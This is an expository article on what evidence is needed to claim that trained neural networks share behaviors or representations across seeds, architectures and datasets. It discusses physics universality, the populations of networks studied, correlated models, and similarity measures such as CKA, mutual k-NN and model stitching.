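# Evidence standards for claims that neural networks share behavior across architectures and random seeds

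## What it means to say that trained networks share a behavior

Neural networks are programs whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers, the weights, which an automatic procedure called training adjusts until the network does a task well. Two training runs almost never end with the same weights. Researchers nevertheless often report that separately trained networks have loss curves that coincide once rescaled, form similar internal detectors, or learn the same algorithm. A universality claim is the more general claim that every or nearly every network in a stated population shows a stated behavior within a stated tolerance. Much research depends on such claims, since researchers who study the inner workings of one network usually hope to learn about others as well.

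### How training works and what can vary

A network computes a function f(x; θ), where x is an input such as a photograph, θ is the full list of weights, and the output might be a label such as "cat". Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, name four components of a deep learning system: architecture, data, task and learning rule. The architecture is the fixed design of the network, meaning its layers, how they connect and what operations they perform. The data are examples, often pairs of an input and its correct answer. The task, or objective, takes the form of a loss L(θ), a number that is high when the network does badly on the data. The learning rule, or optimizer, lowers the loss in small steps. In its simplest form each step is

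θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

where the gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest and the learning rate η scales the step. In practice the optimizer usually estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, and repeats the step many thousands of times.

The optimizer is one part of the training recipe, which also includes the learning-rate schedule, normalization, data filtering, rules for scaling up, and the software's defaults. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, mainly the starting weights and the order of the data. Changing only the seed is the smallest variation an experimenter can make.

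Comparing two networks weight by weight is mostly useless, even when they share an architecture. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) points out that shuffling the units within a layer, along with their connections, produces a network that computes exactly the same function. A layer of 96 units allows about 10¹⁵⁰ such shuffles. Researchers therefore compare the networks' outputs, loss, or representations. A representation is the vector of activations that a network produces at some layer for a given input.

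### Universality in physics

The term comes from the physics of phase transitions. When a liquid and its vapor are heated together in a sealed vessel at the right overall density, the difference between their densities falls to zero at a critical temperature T_c. The magnetization of a uniaxial magnet, one whose crystal structure favors a single axis of magnetization, also falls to zero at its own critical temperature. Just below T_c, both quantities shrink as (T_c − T)^β. The two materials have little in common and their critical temperatures differ, yet the exponent β is the same. Pelissetto and Vicari (2002), in *Critical Phenomena and Renormalization-Group Theory*, give its theoretical value as 0.3265 ± 0.0003.

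Physicists can say in advance which systems should share this number. The class is named after the Ising model, a simple model of a magnet, and contains three-dimensional systems with short-range interactions and a scalar order parameter (a single number, such as density or magnetization, that tells the phases apart). Physicists also have a theory of why other details don't affect the number, based on the renormalization group, a procedure that repeatedly averages a system over larger and larger blocks. The averaging shrinks some differences between materials, so systems that started out very different approach the same fixed point, which determines the exponents. Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, stresses that universality implies stability of behavior under perturbation, and that this stability itself needs an explanation.

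The theory also predicts where the agreement should fail. Magnets have a symmetry between up and down that fluids lack, so fluids show small corrections away from the critical point that magnets do not. Early experiments led physicists to expect that ionic fluids governed by long-range electric forces would follow a different law. Pelissetto and Vicari report a later consensus that all ionic fluids belong to the Ising class, though they may show Ising behavior only in an extremely small range of temperatures. An experimenter who stopped short of that range would have obtained the wrong exponent even with accurate measurements.

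The measurements are also imperfect. *Improved high-temperature expansion and critical equation of state of three-dimensional Ising-like systems* lists two liquid–vapor experiments that gave β as 0.324 and 0.341, each with a quoted uncertainty of 0.002. The larger value differs from the theoretical one by about seven times that uncertainty. Physicists can accept a few such discrepancies because theory and evidence from many other systems also support the universality class.

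Deep learning mostly lacks both a defined class of systems that share a behavior and a theory of which details don't affect that behavior. Simon and colleagues describe a partial exception. As the number of units per layer goes to infinity, every way of scaling the weights and learning rate that avoids both trivial and exploding behavior leads to one of two limits, one in which the internal features stay fixed during training and one in which they change. This classification applies to infinitely wide networks, and no comparable one exists for the architectures, datasets and training recipes that people use in practice.

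### Early evidence in neural networks

Li and colleagues asked whether networks that perform equally well also learn the same internal features. They trained four networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, using a slightly modified version of the 2012 architecture AlexNet and changing only the random starting weights. The four networks classified between 58.65 and 58.84 percent of the validation images correctly. The team then matched each unit in one network with the unit in the same layer of another whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. In the first convolutional layer, 17 percent of units had no match with a correlation above 0.5. That share was 37, 63, 92 and 75 percent in the second through fifth layers.

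Some of this mismatch arose because each unit could be matched with only one unit in the other network. One network might represent human faces with six units and another with five, which would leave one unit unmatched. Li and colleagues therefore also predicted each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network, with a penalty that favored sums of few units. An average of 4.7 units sufficed in the first layer and 2.5 in the second, so small groups of units carried similar information even where individual units did not match. In the deeper layers, the predictions were poor with or without the penalty, for reasons the team could not fully explain. The unit-matching percentages come from one pair of networks, and Li and colleagues left other architectures and other subsets of the data to future work.

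Olah, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) proposed a bolder version of the idea in *Zoom In*, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." A feature here is a unit, or a combination of units, that responds to a recognizable property of the input. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that connect them. They had found curve detectors, and detectors for a boundary between fine and coarse texture, in four vision architectures: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network. They also saw a couple of low-level features recur in models trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, instead of ImageNet.

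Olah and colleagues called this evidence anecdotal. They were also wary of using correlation as a test, because a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would fire on many of the same pictures despite being different features. They wanted researchers to show that the same features form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each. This is a much harder test than the one Li and colleagues ran, and evidence from a few low-level detectors in a handful of vision models does not come close to meeting it.

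### Universality as evidence for a theory

By 2026, Simon and colleagues were citing universal phenomena as evidence for their argument that a mathematical theory of how networks learn is emerging. They propose to call it learning mechanics. Their other four lines of evidence are simplified settings that mathematicians can solve exactly, informative limits such as infinite width, simple empirical laws, and a growing understanding of training settings such as the learning rate.

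Simon and colleagues gather three kinds of findings about what different systems share. First, different architectures often perform about equally well on the same task. In diffusion models, which generate images from random noise, two quite different architectures even produce nearly identical images when they start from the same noise. Second, different datasets share statistical structure. For example, word frequencies follow a similar power law in many languages. Third, separately trained networks often form similar representations, sometimes even across images and text, an observation behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Simon and colleagues reason that a behavior common to many systems should depend mainly on what those systems have in common, and should therefore have a simpler description than any single system does.

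That reasoning works only if the systems differ in the respects that the theory is supposed to ignore. For example, Simon and colleagues note that convolutional networks and transformers reach similar performance in computer vision when researchers match their computing budget, data size and training recipe. This result supports the view that the choice between these architectures matters little under matched conditions. It does not show how much the recipe matters, since the recipe did not vary.

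Simon and colleagues say that nobody fully knows in which settings representations converge, or how far, and that apparent convergence depends crucially on the measure of similarity. Their ten open problems include in what sense differently trained models learn similar representations, and what the "representation universality classes" might be. Physicists have already answered the corresponding question for fluids and magnets. Simon and colleagues also expect their theory to break down in many small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases, so the population it covers cannot be all neural networks.

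### The form of a universality claim

A claim of this kind becomes testable once it takes the following form: for networks in population P, trained under conditions C, behavior B holds within tolerance ε. Write b(f) for the measured behavior of a network f, b* for the value that the networks supposedly share, and d for a distance between behaviors. The claim is then that

d(b(f), b*) ≤ ε

for every f in P trained under C. If the claim covers only "nearly every" network, it needs one more number, the share of exceptions it allows. Many studies have no b* and compare networks in pairs instead. The two versions are close relatives: when d is a proper distance, networks that all lie within ε of b* lie within 2ε of one another.

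The physical example fits this form well. P is the Ising class, C is closeness to the critical point, B is the power law with its exponent β, and ε comes from measurement error. For Li and colleagues, P would be their AlexNet-style networks and C would be ImageNet with one training recipe. If B is validation accuracy, the four networks agree to within 0.2 percentage points. If B requires every unit to have a counterpart with a correlation above 0.5, the claim fails in every convolutional layer.

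Claims also differ in what they allow to change.

| Claim across | What changes | What typically stays fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | Starting weights, order of data | Everything else | The four networks of Li and colleagues |
| Sizes | Width, depth, number of weights | Architectural family, data | Loss falling as a power of model size |
| Architectures | Layers, connections, operations | Data, objective | Diffusion models that turn the same noise into the same picture |
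| Datasets | Training examples | Architecture, objective | Low-level features in models trained on ImageNet and on Places365 |
| Modalities | Kind of data, such as images or text | Little beyond the general method | Similar representations in vision and language models |

Evidence for a claim in one row does not carry over to another. Suppose a laboratory trains 200 image classifiers of one architecture on photographs in which cows nearly always stand on grass, changing only the seed. All 200 rely on the grass. When the experimenters edit it out, each network recognizes between 20 and 24 percent of the cows. This is excellent evidence that the behavior is shared across seeds. The laboratory then trains the same architecture on photographs of cows in barns, on roads and on beaches, and the new networks recognize 90 percent of cows without grass. The original finding still holds for networks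 trained on the original photographs. Training another 2,000 seeds on those photographs would have made the estimate more precise, but would not have shown what happens when the photographs or the architecture change.

In 2022 Jones and colleagues proposed that adversarially robust networks, which are trained to resist small malicious changes to the input, learn similar representations whatever their architecture, starting weights or learning settings. Their experiments used ImageNet and looked mainly at representations. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) repeated the comparison with four measures of similarity and three datasets. All four measures rose with robustness on ImageNet, as the proposal predicts, but only one showed a significant relationship with robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and on a 100-class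 subset of ImageNet.

As robustness increased, the networks also agreed less often on the labels of ordinary images, even on ImageNet, where their representations became more similar. Klabunde and colleagues traced this difference to the final classification layer and found that retraining it made the predictions more similar. The original observation about representations therefore held on ImageNet but did not extend to other datasets or to the networks' predictions.

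### What else could explain an agreement

Networks can agree by chance. If training leads to one of two equally common solutions, two independent runs will match half the time, and four will all match one time in eight. Agreement among a handful of networks is therefore weak evidence when the behavior has only a few possible outcomes.

A coarse measure can also make different networks look the same. Li and colleagues report networks that classify 58.65 and 58.84 percent of images correctly. Two networks with those accuracies could both be right on as few as about 17.5 percent of the images, with one right and the other wrong on more than 80 percent. Nobody expects real networks to differ that much, but accuracy alone cannot rule it out, and units in the networks' middle layers matched poorly even though the accuracies were nearly equal.

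Networks may also agree because of a confounder, a factor they share that could produce the agreement by itself. Curve detectors in four architectures might reflect something general about how networks learn to see, or they might reflect the ImageNet photographs that people usually train such networks on. Finding similar low-level features in networks trained on Places365 weakens the second explanation somewhat, but Places365 also consists of photographs, and photographs of scenes contain many curved edges.

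The remaining possibility is that the behavior is a real regularity of the population. Such a regularity should persist with more runs, with finer measures, and when experimenters vary the factors that the original networks shared. How much they must vary these factors depends on the claim. If C specifies ImageNet, it is fine that all the networks were trained on ImageNet, because the claim covers only such networks. But if the claim is about vision networks in general, the shared training data could explain the entire result.

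## Which networks the claim is about

"Neural networks learn X" can mean that every network anyone could build learns X, or only that the models available for download this year do. The second claim needs far less evidence. Researchers work with five main kinds of network population.

| Population | How a network gets into it | What can support a claim about it |
|---|---|---|
| Networks that a theorem covers | It meets the theorem's assumptions | A proof, which covers every member at once |
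| Networks that train successfully | It reaches a stated level of performance | Tests on deliberately varied networks; one clear exception refutes "every" |
| Random draws from a search space | A sampling rule picks it from a defined list of designs | An estimate, with a margin of error, of how common the behavior is on that list |
| Publicly released models | Someone trained it and chose to publish it | A survey of the collection, which describes that collection |
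| Networks built by current practice | It follows the methods in common use at a stated time | New networks trained by those methods, until the methods change |

Nobody has a list of all the networks that train successfully, so researchers can't sample from them at random. They often study released models instead, because these are already trained, and hope to learn about a larger population. How far their findings generalize depends on how the models were selected.

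### A population fixed by a theorem

The mathematics of very wide networks offers an exact population. Suppose one training step uses the input x′. To first order, the step changes the network's output on another input x in proportion to the neural tangent kernel,

K(x, x′) = ⟨∇f(x; θ), ∇f(x′; θ)⟩

which multiplies together the gradients of the output, with respect to the weights, at the two inputs. In an ordinary network the kernel changes as the weights change. In 2018 Jacot and colleagues showed that in plain multilayer networks it settles down as the layers get wider. In the limit it no longer depends on the random starting weights, and training no longer alters it.

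Yang and Littwin (2021), in *Tensor Programs IIb*, proved that the same holds for a much larger class. They call a statement architecturally universal if it is true of any "reasonable" architecture, meaning one whose computation can be written as a Tensor Program. Such a program starts from random vectors and matrices and has three kinds of instruction. It can multiply a vector by a matrix or its transpose, apply a function to vectors coordinate by coordinate, or average a vector's coordinates. These instructions can express convolutional, recurrent and residual networks, transformers, and combinations of them. The theorem also requires that the functions' derivatives grow no faster than a polynomial, that the starting weights be drawn independently from a normal distribution, and that each layer be scaled in a particular way with its width n.

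Yang and Littwin hold the architecture, depth, data and number of training steps fixed while n goes to infinity. With one example per step and a learning rate of 1, the output on every input x then obeys

fₜ₊₁(x) − fₜ(x) = −K∞(x, xₜ) L′ₜ(fₜ(xₜ))

where xₜ is the example at step t, L′ₜ is the slope of the loss, and K∞ is the kernel's limiting value. The reason is easiest to see in a network with one hidden layer. Its output adds up n units, each with a weight of about 1/√n. A training step changes each unit's activation by only about 1/√n, but the n small changes add up to a change in the output that does not shrink with n. The network can therefore learn while its individual activations stay almost where they started.

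The architectures share the form of this equation, but K∞ differs between them, so two architectures can still label the same photograph differently. Even two seeds of one architecture can end with different functions, because the output before training remains random in the limit.

The theorem does not apply to ordinary finite networks because it gives no rate of convergence. For any tolerance ε, some width is large enough, but the theorem does not show whether that width is 1,000 units or 10 billion. The required width also depends on depth, data and training time, which engineers usually increase along with width. Of the two infinite-width limits, the theorem describes the one in which internal features stay fixed. It therefore cannot support a claim that trained networks learn similar features, even though it covers nearly every architecture in use.

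### Random draws from a list of designs

An experimenter can also define an exact population of finite networks by listing the designs in advance. Researchers have made such lists to study automated network design. NAS-Bench-101, a 2019 benchmark, covers about 423,000 small convolutional networks. Each network repeats a block of up to five operations, and the list contains every distinct way of wiring such a block within a limit on the number of connections. The benchmark includes results from training each design three times on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images.

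Because the list is complete, a researcher can give every design, good or bad, the same chance of being selected. If 300 randomly selected designs all show a behavior, the researcher can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 percent of the designs on the list lack it. Released models cannot support this kind of estimate, because nobody knows how likely each possible network was to be released.

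However, the conclusion applies only to the designs on the list. NAS-Bench-101 contains no transformers and covers only one dataset and one training recipe. Sampling every design with equal probability also gives a lot of weight to designs that nobody would use. Because the benchmark records only results such as accuracy and training time, a researcher who wants to compare representations has to retrain the sampled networks.

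### A collection of released models

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a much more varied population of 162 vision models: 99 convolutional networks, 51 transformers, 9 MLP-Mixers (which rely on simple fully connected layers) and 3 hybrids. Most of the models came from an earlier study's collection. The researchers showed each model 22,248 photographs, 12 from each of 1,854 object categories, and recorded the representation in its next-to-last layer.

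For each model, they computed how similarly it represented each pair of photographs, then approximated this table of similarities with 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a number of zero or more. One dimension might give high numbers to animals, and another to images with a certain texture. Because all the models were given the same photographs, dimensions from different models can be compared directly.

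To compare two models, Mahner and colleagues paired off their dimensions one to one so that the total agreement was as high as possible. They measured agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between two dimensions, and corrected it for the agreement that arises when the photographs are shuffled. The universality score of dimension k in model m is the average over all the other models,

u(m, k) = (1/(M − 1)) Σ s(m, k; m′)

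where M is 162 and s is the corrected agreement between the dimension and its partner in model m′.

The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with an average near 0.2. To estimate a ceiling, Mahner and colleagues repeated the factorization of each model from different random starts and found a median agreement of 0.84. The most widely shared dimension reached 64 percent of that ceiling. They note that the proper ceiling is probably lower, because they never retrained a network from a new seed.

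The score depends on which models are in the set. Suppose all 99 convolutional networks shared a dimension perfectly and no other model had it. Its score would be 98/161, or 0.61, higher than any score in the study. If instead only the 9 MLP-Mixers shared a dimension perfectly, it would score 8/161, or 0.05. Each dimension would be equally typical of its architecture, and the scores would differ only because the set contains eleven times as many convolutional networks as MLP-Mixers.

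The same effect appears in the team's controls, which used 79 untrained architectures with random weights. The dimensions of these networks scored 0.047 on average when compared with the 162 models, little more than the 0.030 for random noise. When compared with one another, they averaged 0.223, slightly more than the trained models did among themselves. Untrained networks evidently share a good deal of structure, but most of it differs from the structure that trained networks share.

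Mahner and colleagues also checked how much their ranking of models depended on which models they included. Rankings recomputed from random subsets of 32 models had a median correlation of 0.97 with the original. When they scored each model only against models from other architectural families, the correlation was 0.83. These results are reassuring about the order of the scores, but the correlations would be just as high if every score had fallen by half. Resampling also draws only on the 162 models in the collection, so it gives no information about designs outside it.

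Finally, the team compared groups of models that differed mainly in architecture, objective or training data, and concluded that no single factor explains universality. This finding is weaker than it may sound. Architecture made no significant difference, but the confidence interval includes effects as large as 29 percent of the variance. Among 23 networks with the same architecture and training images, the type of task accounted for an estimated 60 percent of the variance.

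### Why related models count for less

The 162 models provide fewer than 162 independent pieces of evidence, because at least 35 of them use the same architecture, ResNet-50, and 25 of those were also trained on the same images. Survey statisticians have long had a correction for this sort of problem, which arises when they question several people from the same neighborhood.

Suppose n models fall into families of m. Each model yields a measurement with variance σ², two models from the same family have correlation r, and models from different families are uncorrelated. The sum of the measurements in one family then has variance mσ²[1 + (m − 1)r], so the average over all n models has variance (σ²/n)[1 + (m − 1)r]. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits the factor in brackets, known as the design effect, to Kish's work of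 1965. Dividing by it gives the number of independent models that would estimate the average equally well:

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With 160 models in 16 families of 10 and a within-family correlation of r = 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the effective number of independent models is about 29. Adding more members to these families barely helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 16/0.5 = 32. Adding 16 new families of 10 would double it to about 58.

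The formula assumes that different families are independent, which looks doubtful for language models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the whole panel is treated as one family, the nine models are equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one.

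Other tasks give similar results. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five language models were equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that the errors of 15 models on rough numerical estimates had an average correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme items. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than between them, so sorting these models into families would have missed most of the dependence.

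These figures concern errors on particular tasks and should not be applied to a study of representations. When models from different families make the same mistakes, that could also be the shared behavior that a universality claim predicts. A correlation does not show whether two models agree because one descends from the other, because their training data overlap, or because separate training runs arrived at the same result. If all 160 models show the behavior, the results contain no variation from which to estimate r. The grouping into families therefore has to come from the models' history.

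### Reconstructing family trees

Some developers record which existing model they adapted to make their own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analyzed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public repository, and used these records to link models to their parents. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants. Models in the same family had more similar metadata, such as licenses, languages and tasks, than random pairs did. Models adapted from the same parent also tended to resemble each other more than they resembled the parent. This metadata can show which models are related, but not how similarly they behave.

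When records of a model's descent are missing, researchers can try to infer it from the model's behavior. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLM DNA*, gave 305 language models the same 600 prompts, converted each reply into a vector that captures its meaning, and compressed each model's vectors into a short signature. They trained a classifier to tell documented relatives from random pairs, and the best version ranked a related pair above a random one 99 percent of the time. The rule that models from the same organization are related found only a third of the related pairs, so a researcher who counts organizations may badly misjudge the number of families.

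Two other models came from versions of Meta's Llama that their makers had not specified, and the signatures also suggested which ones. An earlier method, *PhyloLM* (2024), built a tree of 111 open models and 14 from OpenAI. It recovered the known relationships within the Mistral family, though in one test it misplaced the root.

The methods that build such trees treat similar outputs as a sign of common descent, which weakens the trees as evidence about universality. If separately trained models converge, the methods may mistakenly place some of them on the same branch. Wu and colleagues report high accuracy, which suggests that common descent usually makes outputs more similar than convergence does, at least among the pairs they tested.

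Comparing weights avoids this problem, but it only tests whether one model inherited weights from another. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes a trial with two models that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training data. The test correctly gave no sign that they were related, since neither had inherited weights from the other. But their shared architecture, dataset or training recipe could still explain an agreement between them.

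### Failed runs and abandoned designs

Released models are also a selected sample, because engineers drop designs that perform poorly and runs that break down, and they seldom publish either. Suppose laboratories try 1,000 designs, of which 400 show some behavior. Half of those 400 perform well enough to release, but only 12 of the other 600 do. Of the 212 released networks, 94 percent show the behavior, compared with 40 percent of all the designs tried.

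The 94 percent figure is right for someone who works with released models, but it is far too high as an estimate of how often training produces the behavior. The filter distorts the result only when the behavior is correlated with success. If half of each group had survived, 40 percent of the released networks would show the behavior, the same share as among all the trained networks. Researchers can check for this distortion by training some of the rejected designs, or by sampling from a collection such as NAS-Bench-101, which keeps its poor performers.

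Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their collection favors systems suited to tasks that people find useful, which affects how to interpret their most interesting result. Human raters judged that 80 percent of the most widely shared dimensions grouped images at least partly by a recognizable concept, while 78 percent of the least shared had no clear meaning. Perhaps any system that learns to see will form such concepts. But people also mostly build and release networks that sort objects into categories people care about, and this alone could make those concepts common in the collection. The 25 networks trained on assorted visual tasks, many of which have nothing to do with naming objects, had unusually low scores. This fits the second explanation, though these networks were also all trained on the same narrow set of images.

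Simon and colleagues observe that universal phenomena have appeared more often as deep learning has "converged on best practices." Networks may have become more alike partly because engineers now make the same choices. This is compatible with a claim about networks built by current practice, because those choices help define which networks the claim covers. But the claim needs a date, because a new architecture or optimizer could make it false.

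### When a restriction is legitimate

Researchers often limit a claim to "well-trained networks," which can be legitimate. Physicists limit the law for fluids and magnets to temperatures near the critical point, and they can measure the temperature without knowing the exponent. Yang and Littwin limit their theorem to Tensor Programs, and anyone can check whether a network qualifies before training it. A minimum accuracy on a named test works the same way, provided researchers set it before they look at the behavior and report how many networks it excluded.

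The claim becomes circular when researchers use the behavior to decide which networks the claim covers. Suppose it covers networks that reach at least 90 percent accuracy, and a network that reaches 92 percent lacks the expected feature. If the researcher says that this network was not really well trained, and treats every later exception the same way, no result can count against the claim. One safeguard is to describe in advance a network that would belong to the population but refute the claim. Simon and colleagues would need to do the same for their theory, since its defenders could dismiss almost any exception as one of the special cases it excludes.

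A restriction can also make a claim nearly empty without being circular. Two networks that each label 99 percent of the same images correctly must agree on at least 98 percent of them, however differently they work. The claim that highly accurate networks make similar predictions therefore follows mostly from their accuracy. High accuracy does not guarantee similar representations, though. Among the 101 models for which Mahner and colleagues had ImageNet accuracies, the rank correlation between accuracy and universality was −0.04, so limiting a claim about shared representations to the more accurate models would probably not have strengthened it.

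## What counts as the same behavior

Two networks can match at several levels. The coarsest are loss and accuracy, which each summarize a network's performance on a whole test set in one number. A more detailed comparison checks whether the networks give the same answer to each input, or assign the same probability to each possible answer. Researchers can also compare the representations inside the networks. Finally, they can ask whether the networks run the same internal algorithm, since two programs can sort a list correctly by different methods.

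Networks that assign the same probabilities to every answer must have the same loss and accuracy, but the reverse does not hold. Suppose four networks each label ten photographs, and each gets nine right:

| Photograph | Correct label | Network A | Network B | Network C | Network D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 8 | Various | All correct | All correct | All correct | All correct |
| 9 | Cat | Cat | Cat | Cat | Dog |
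| 10 | Horse | Deer | Deer | Cow | Horse |
| Disagreement with A | | | 0% | 10% | 20% |

In general, if two networks have accuracies a₁ and a₂, the share D of inputs on which their answers differ lies in the range

|a₁ − a₂| ≤ D ≤ min(1, 2 − a₁ − a₂)

Two networks with 90 percent accuracy and independent errors would disagree on at least 18 percent of inputs. If they disagree on far fewer, they tend to fail on the same inputs.

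### Two measures of similar representations

Representations are harder to compare because the units of two networks do not correspond and their layers may differ in width. Many measures avoid these problems by giving both networks the same test inputs and comparing which inputs each network represents similarly.

Suppose a researcher shows n inputs to both networks. Let X be the table of activations in the first network, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y be the same table for the second. After subtracting each column's average, the researcher can compute linear centered kernel alignment, or CKA:

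CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed this measure for comparing networks. An equivalent calculation makes its meaning clearer. For each network, one computes the similarity between every pair of inputs, which gives the tables XXᵀ and YYᵀ. CKA is the cosine of the angle between these two tables, and it equals 1 when they are proportional.

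Rotating a representation or scaling all of it by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching a single feature changes it. For example, if a representation has two uncorrelated features of equal variance and the first is tripled, the CKA between the original and the stretched version is 10/√(2 × 82), or 0.78, although the next layer could cancel the change by dividing the first feature's weights by three. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) points out that CKA is also sensitive to duplicated features. Including one of the two original features twice would give a CKA of 0.95 with the original representation.

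Mutual k-NN uses only each input's k nearest neighbors:

mₖ(X, Y) = (1/n) Σᵢ |Nₖ(i; X) ∩ Nₖ(i; Y)| / k

where Nₖ(i; X) is the set of the k inputs closest to input i in the first network. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) emphasizes that this score depends on which inputs are neighbors and not on how far away they are.

Mutual k-NN and CKA can give very different scores. Suppose each network represents a photograph by a single number. The first places two cats at 0 and 1, two dogs at 10 and 11, and two trucks at 100 and 101. The second swaps the positions of the dogs and the trucks. In both networks, every photograph's nearest neighbor is the other one of its kind, so mutual k-NN with k = 1 is 1. CKA is only 0.11, because the first network places the cats closer to the dogs, while the second places them closer to the trucks. With k = 2, mutual k-NN falls to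 0.5. With k = 5, it returns to 1 because each photograph's neighbors then include all the others.

Mutual k-NN scores also depend on the number of test inputs. Ten neighbors are the closest 1 percent of about 1,000 inputs, but only the closest 0.001 percent of a million. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) repeated a comparison of vision and language models on larger test sets and found a weaker link between a language model's performance and its alignment with vision models. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute the accompanying drop in mutual k-NN at least partly to the larger test sets, because adding inputs while keeping k fixed makes the measure test finer distinctions.

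### Stitching networks together

Researchers can also test whether one network can use another's representation. In model stitching, they connect the early layers of network 1 to the later layers of network 2 through a small added layer, and train only that layer. They divide the accuracy of the combined network by the original accuracy of network 2. A ratio near 1 shows that the added layer can translate network 1's representation into a form that network 2 can use for the task.

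The result of stitching can depend on the direction. Suppose network 1 identifies breeds of cats and dogs, while network 2 keeps only the difference between a cat and a dog. Stitching network 1 into network 2 works well. Stitching network 2 into network 1 fails, because no connecting layer can restore the missing information about breeds. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) therefore recommends stitching in both directions and reporting the lower ratio.

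When a test joins parts of two networks with a connecting layer, the result depends on how flexible that layer is. A linear layer can undo a rotation or a stretch of the representation. A deep layer might do much of the task itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the two networks are alike.

| Change to one representation | Linear CKA | Mutual k-NN | Stitching with a linear layer |
|---|---|---|---|
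| Rotation | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Enlarging everything equally | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stretching one feature | Can lower the score | Can lower the score | No effect |
| Changing distances but not their order | Can lower the score | No effect | Can lower the score |

### Which differences to ignore

Choosing a similarity measure means making a claim about which differences do not matter. One view is that a measure should ignore every invertible linear transformation, meaning any reversible mix of rotation, stretching and shearing. The next layer can exactly undo such a transformation, so the transformation need not affect what the network does.

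Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform rescaling but not every linear transformation. If a representation has at least as many dimensions as there are test inputs, a linear transformation can usually move those inputs to any positions, so a measure that ignores all such transformations cannot distinguish between representations. Such a measure also ignores the relative sizes of features, which affect learning because gradient descent tends to learn the directions with the most variance first.

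*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) studies a family of networks that includes many classifiers and language models. If two of these networks assign exactly the same probabilities to every answer, and their representations are varied enough, then their last hidden layers' representations are the same up to an invertible linear transformation. A researcher who wants to explain outputs therefore has good reason to ignore stretching of the representations, while one who wants to explain learning may not.

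The choice of similarity measure can affect whether architectures appear to matter. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues (2026) compared 35 vision models trained on ImageNet. CKA and other measures that preserve geometry clearly separated models with different architectures or training methods, while a measure that allowed any linear mapping separated them less well. But in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), representations grouped by architecture under both CKA and a more permissive measure.

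Whether models appear to share a representation can depend heavily on the measure. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argues that increasingly capable models converge on a common representation, reports only a very weak trend with CKA, the first measure tried. It then adopts mutual k-NN, on the grounds that CKA's definition of alignment might be too strict for the paper's purposes.

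Shi and colleagues call one criterion stronger than another if every pair of networks that passes the first also passes the second. By their analysis, the hypothesis that models share a common representation, in its ideal form, requires them to agree on all distances between inputs, but the evidence came from a much weaker test of whether inputs have the same neighbors in each model. That evidence may well support a claim about neighborhoods, but it does not establish the larger hypothesis.

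### Diffusion models that produce the same image

Some of the best evidence that models agree on individual outputs comes from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in steps. If the procedure is deterministic, the starting noise fixes the final image, so researchers can give two models the same noise and compare the results. A match is very unlikely to be accidental, because even a small color image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, whereas two classifiers can easily choose the same label by chance.

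*The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models trained on CIFAR-10. Most used U-Nets, which are convolutional networks that shrink an image and then enlarge it, and one used a transformer. The team generated images from the same 10,000 samples of noise with each model and counted how often two models' images scored above 0.6 on a measure designed to detect copied pictures. Even the least similar pair scored above 0.6 about 70 percent of the time. Two other kinds of image generator, GANs and variational autoencoders, showed no such consistency.

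Even in that study, U-Nets agreed much less with transformers than with other U-Nets when the models filled in missing parts of images.

Later work extended the result and partly explained it. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, trained a U-Net and a transformer on each of two sets of 30,000 faces that had no images in common. All four models produced similar images from the same noise. For a model that can only remove noise linearly, the final image is

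x₀ = μ + Σ^(1/2) (Σ + σ²I)^(−1/2) (z − μ)

where z is the starting noise, σ² is its variance, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training images. Two datasets with the same mean and covariance therefore lead to the same image, whatever else differs between them. The images from this formula already resembled those from the real networks. When Wang and colleagues divided the data so that the means or variances differed, the networks' images became markedly less consistent.

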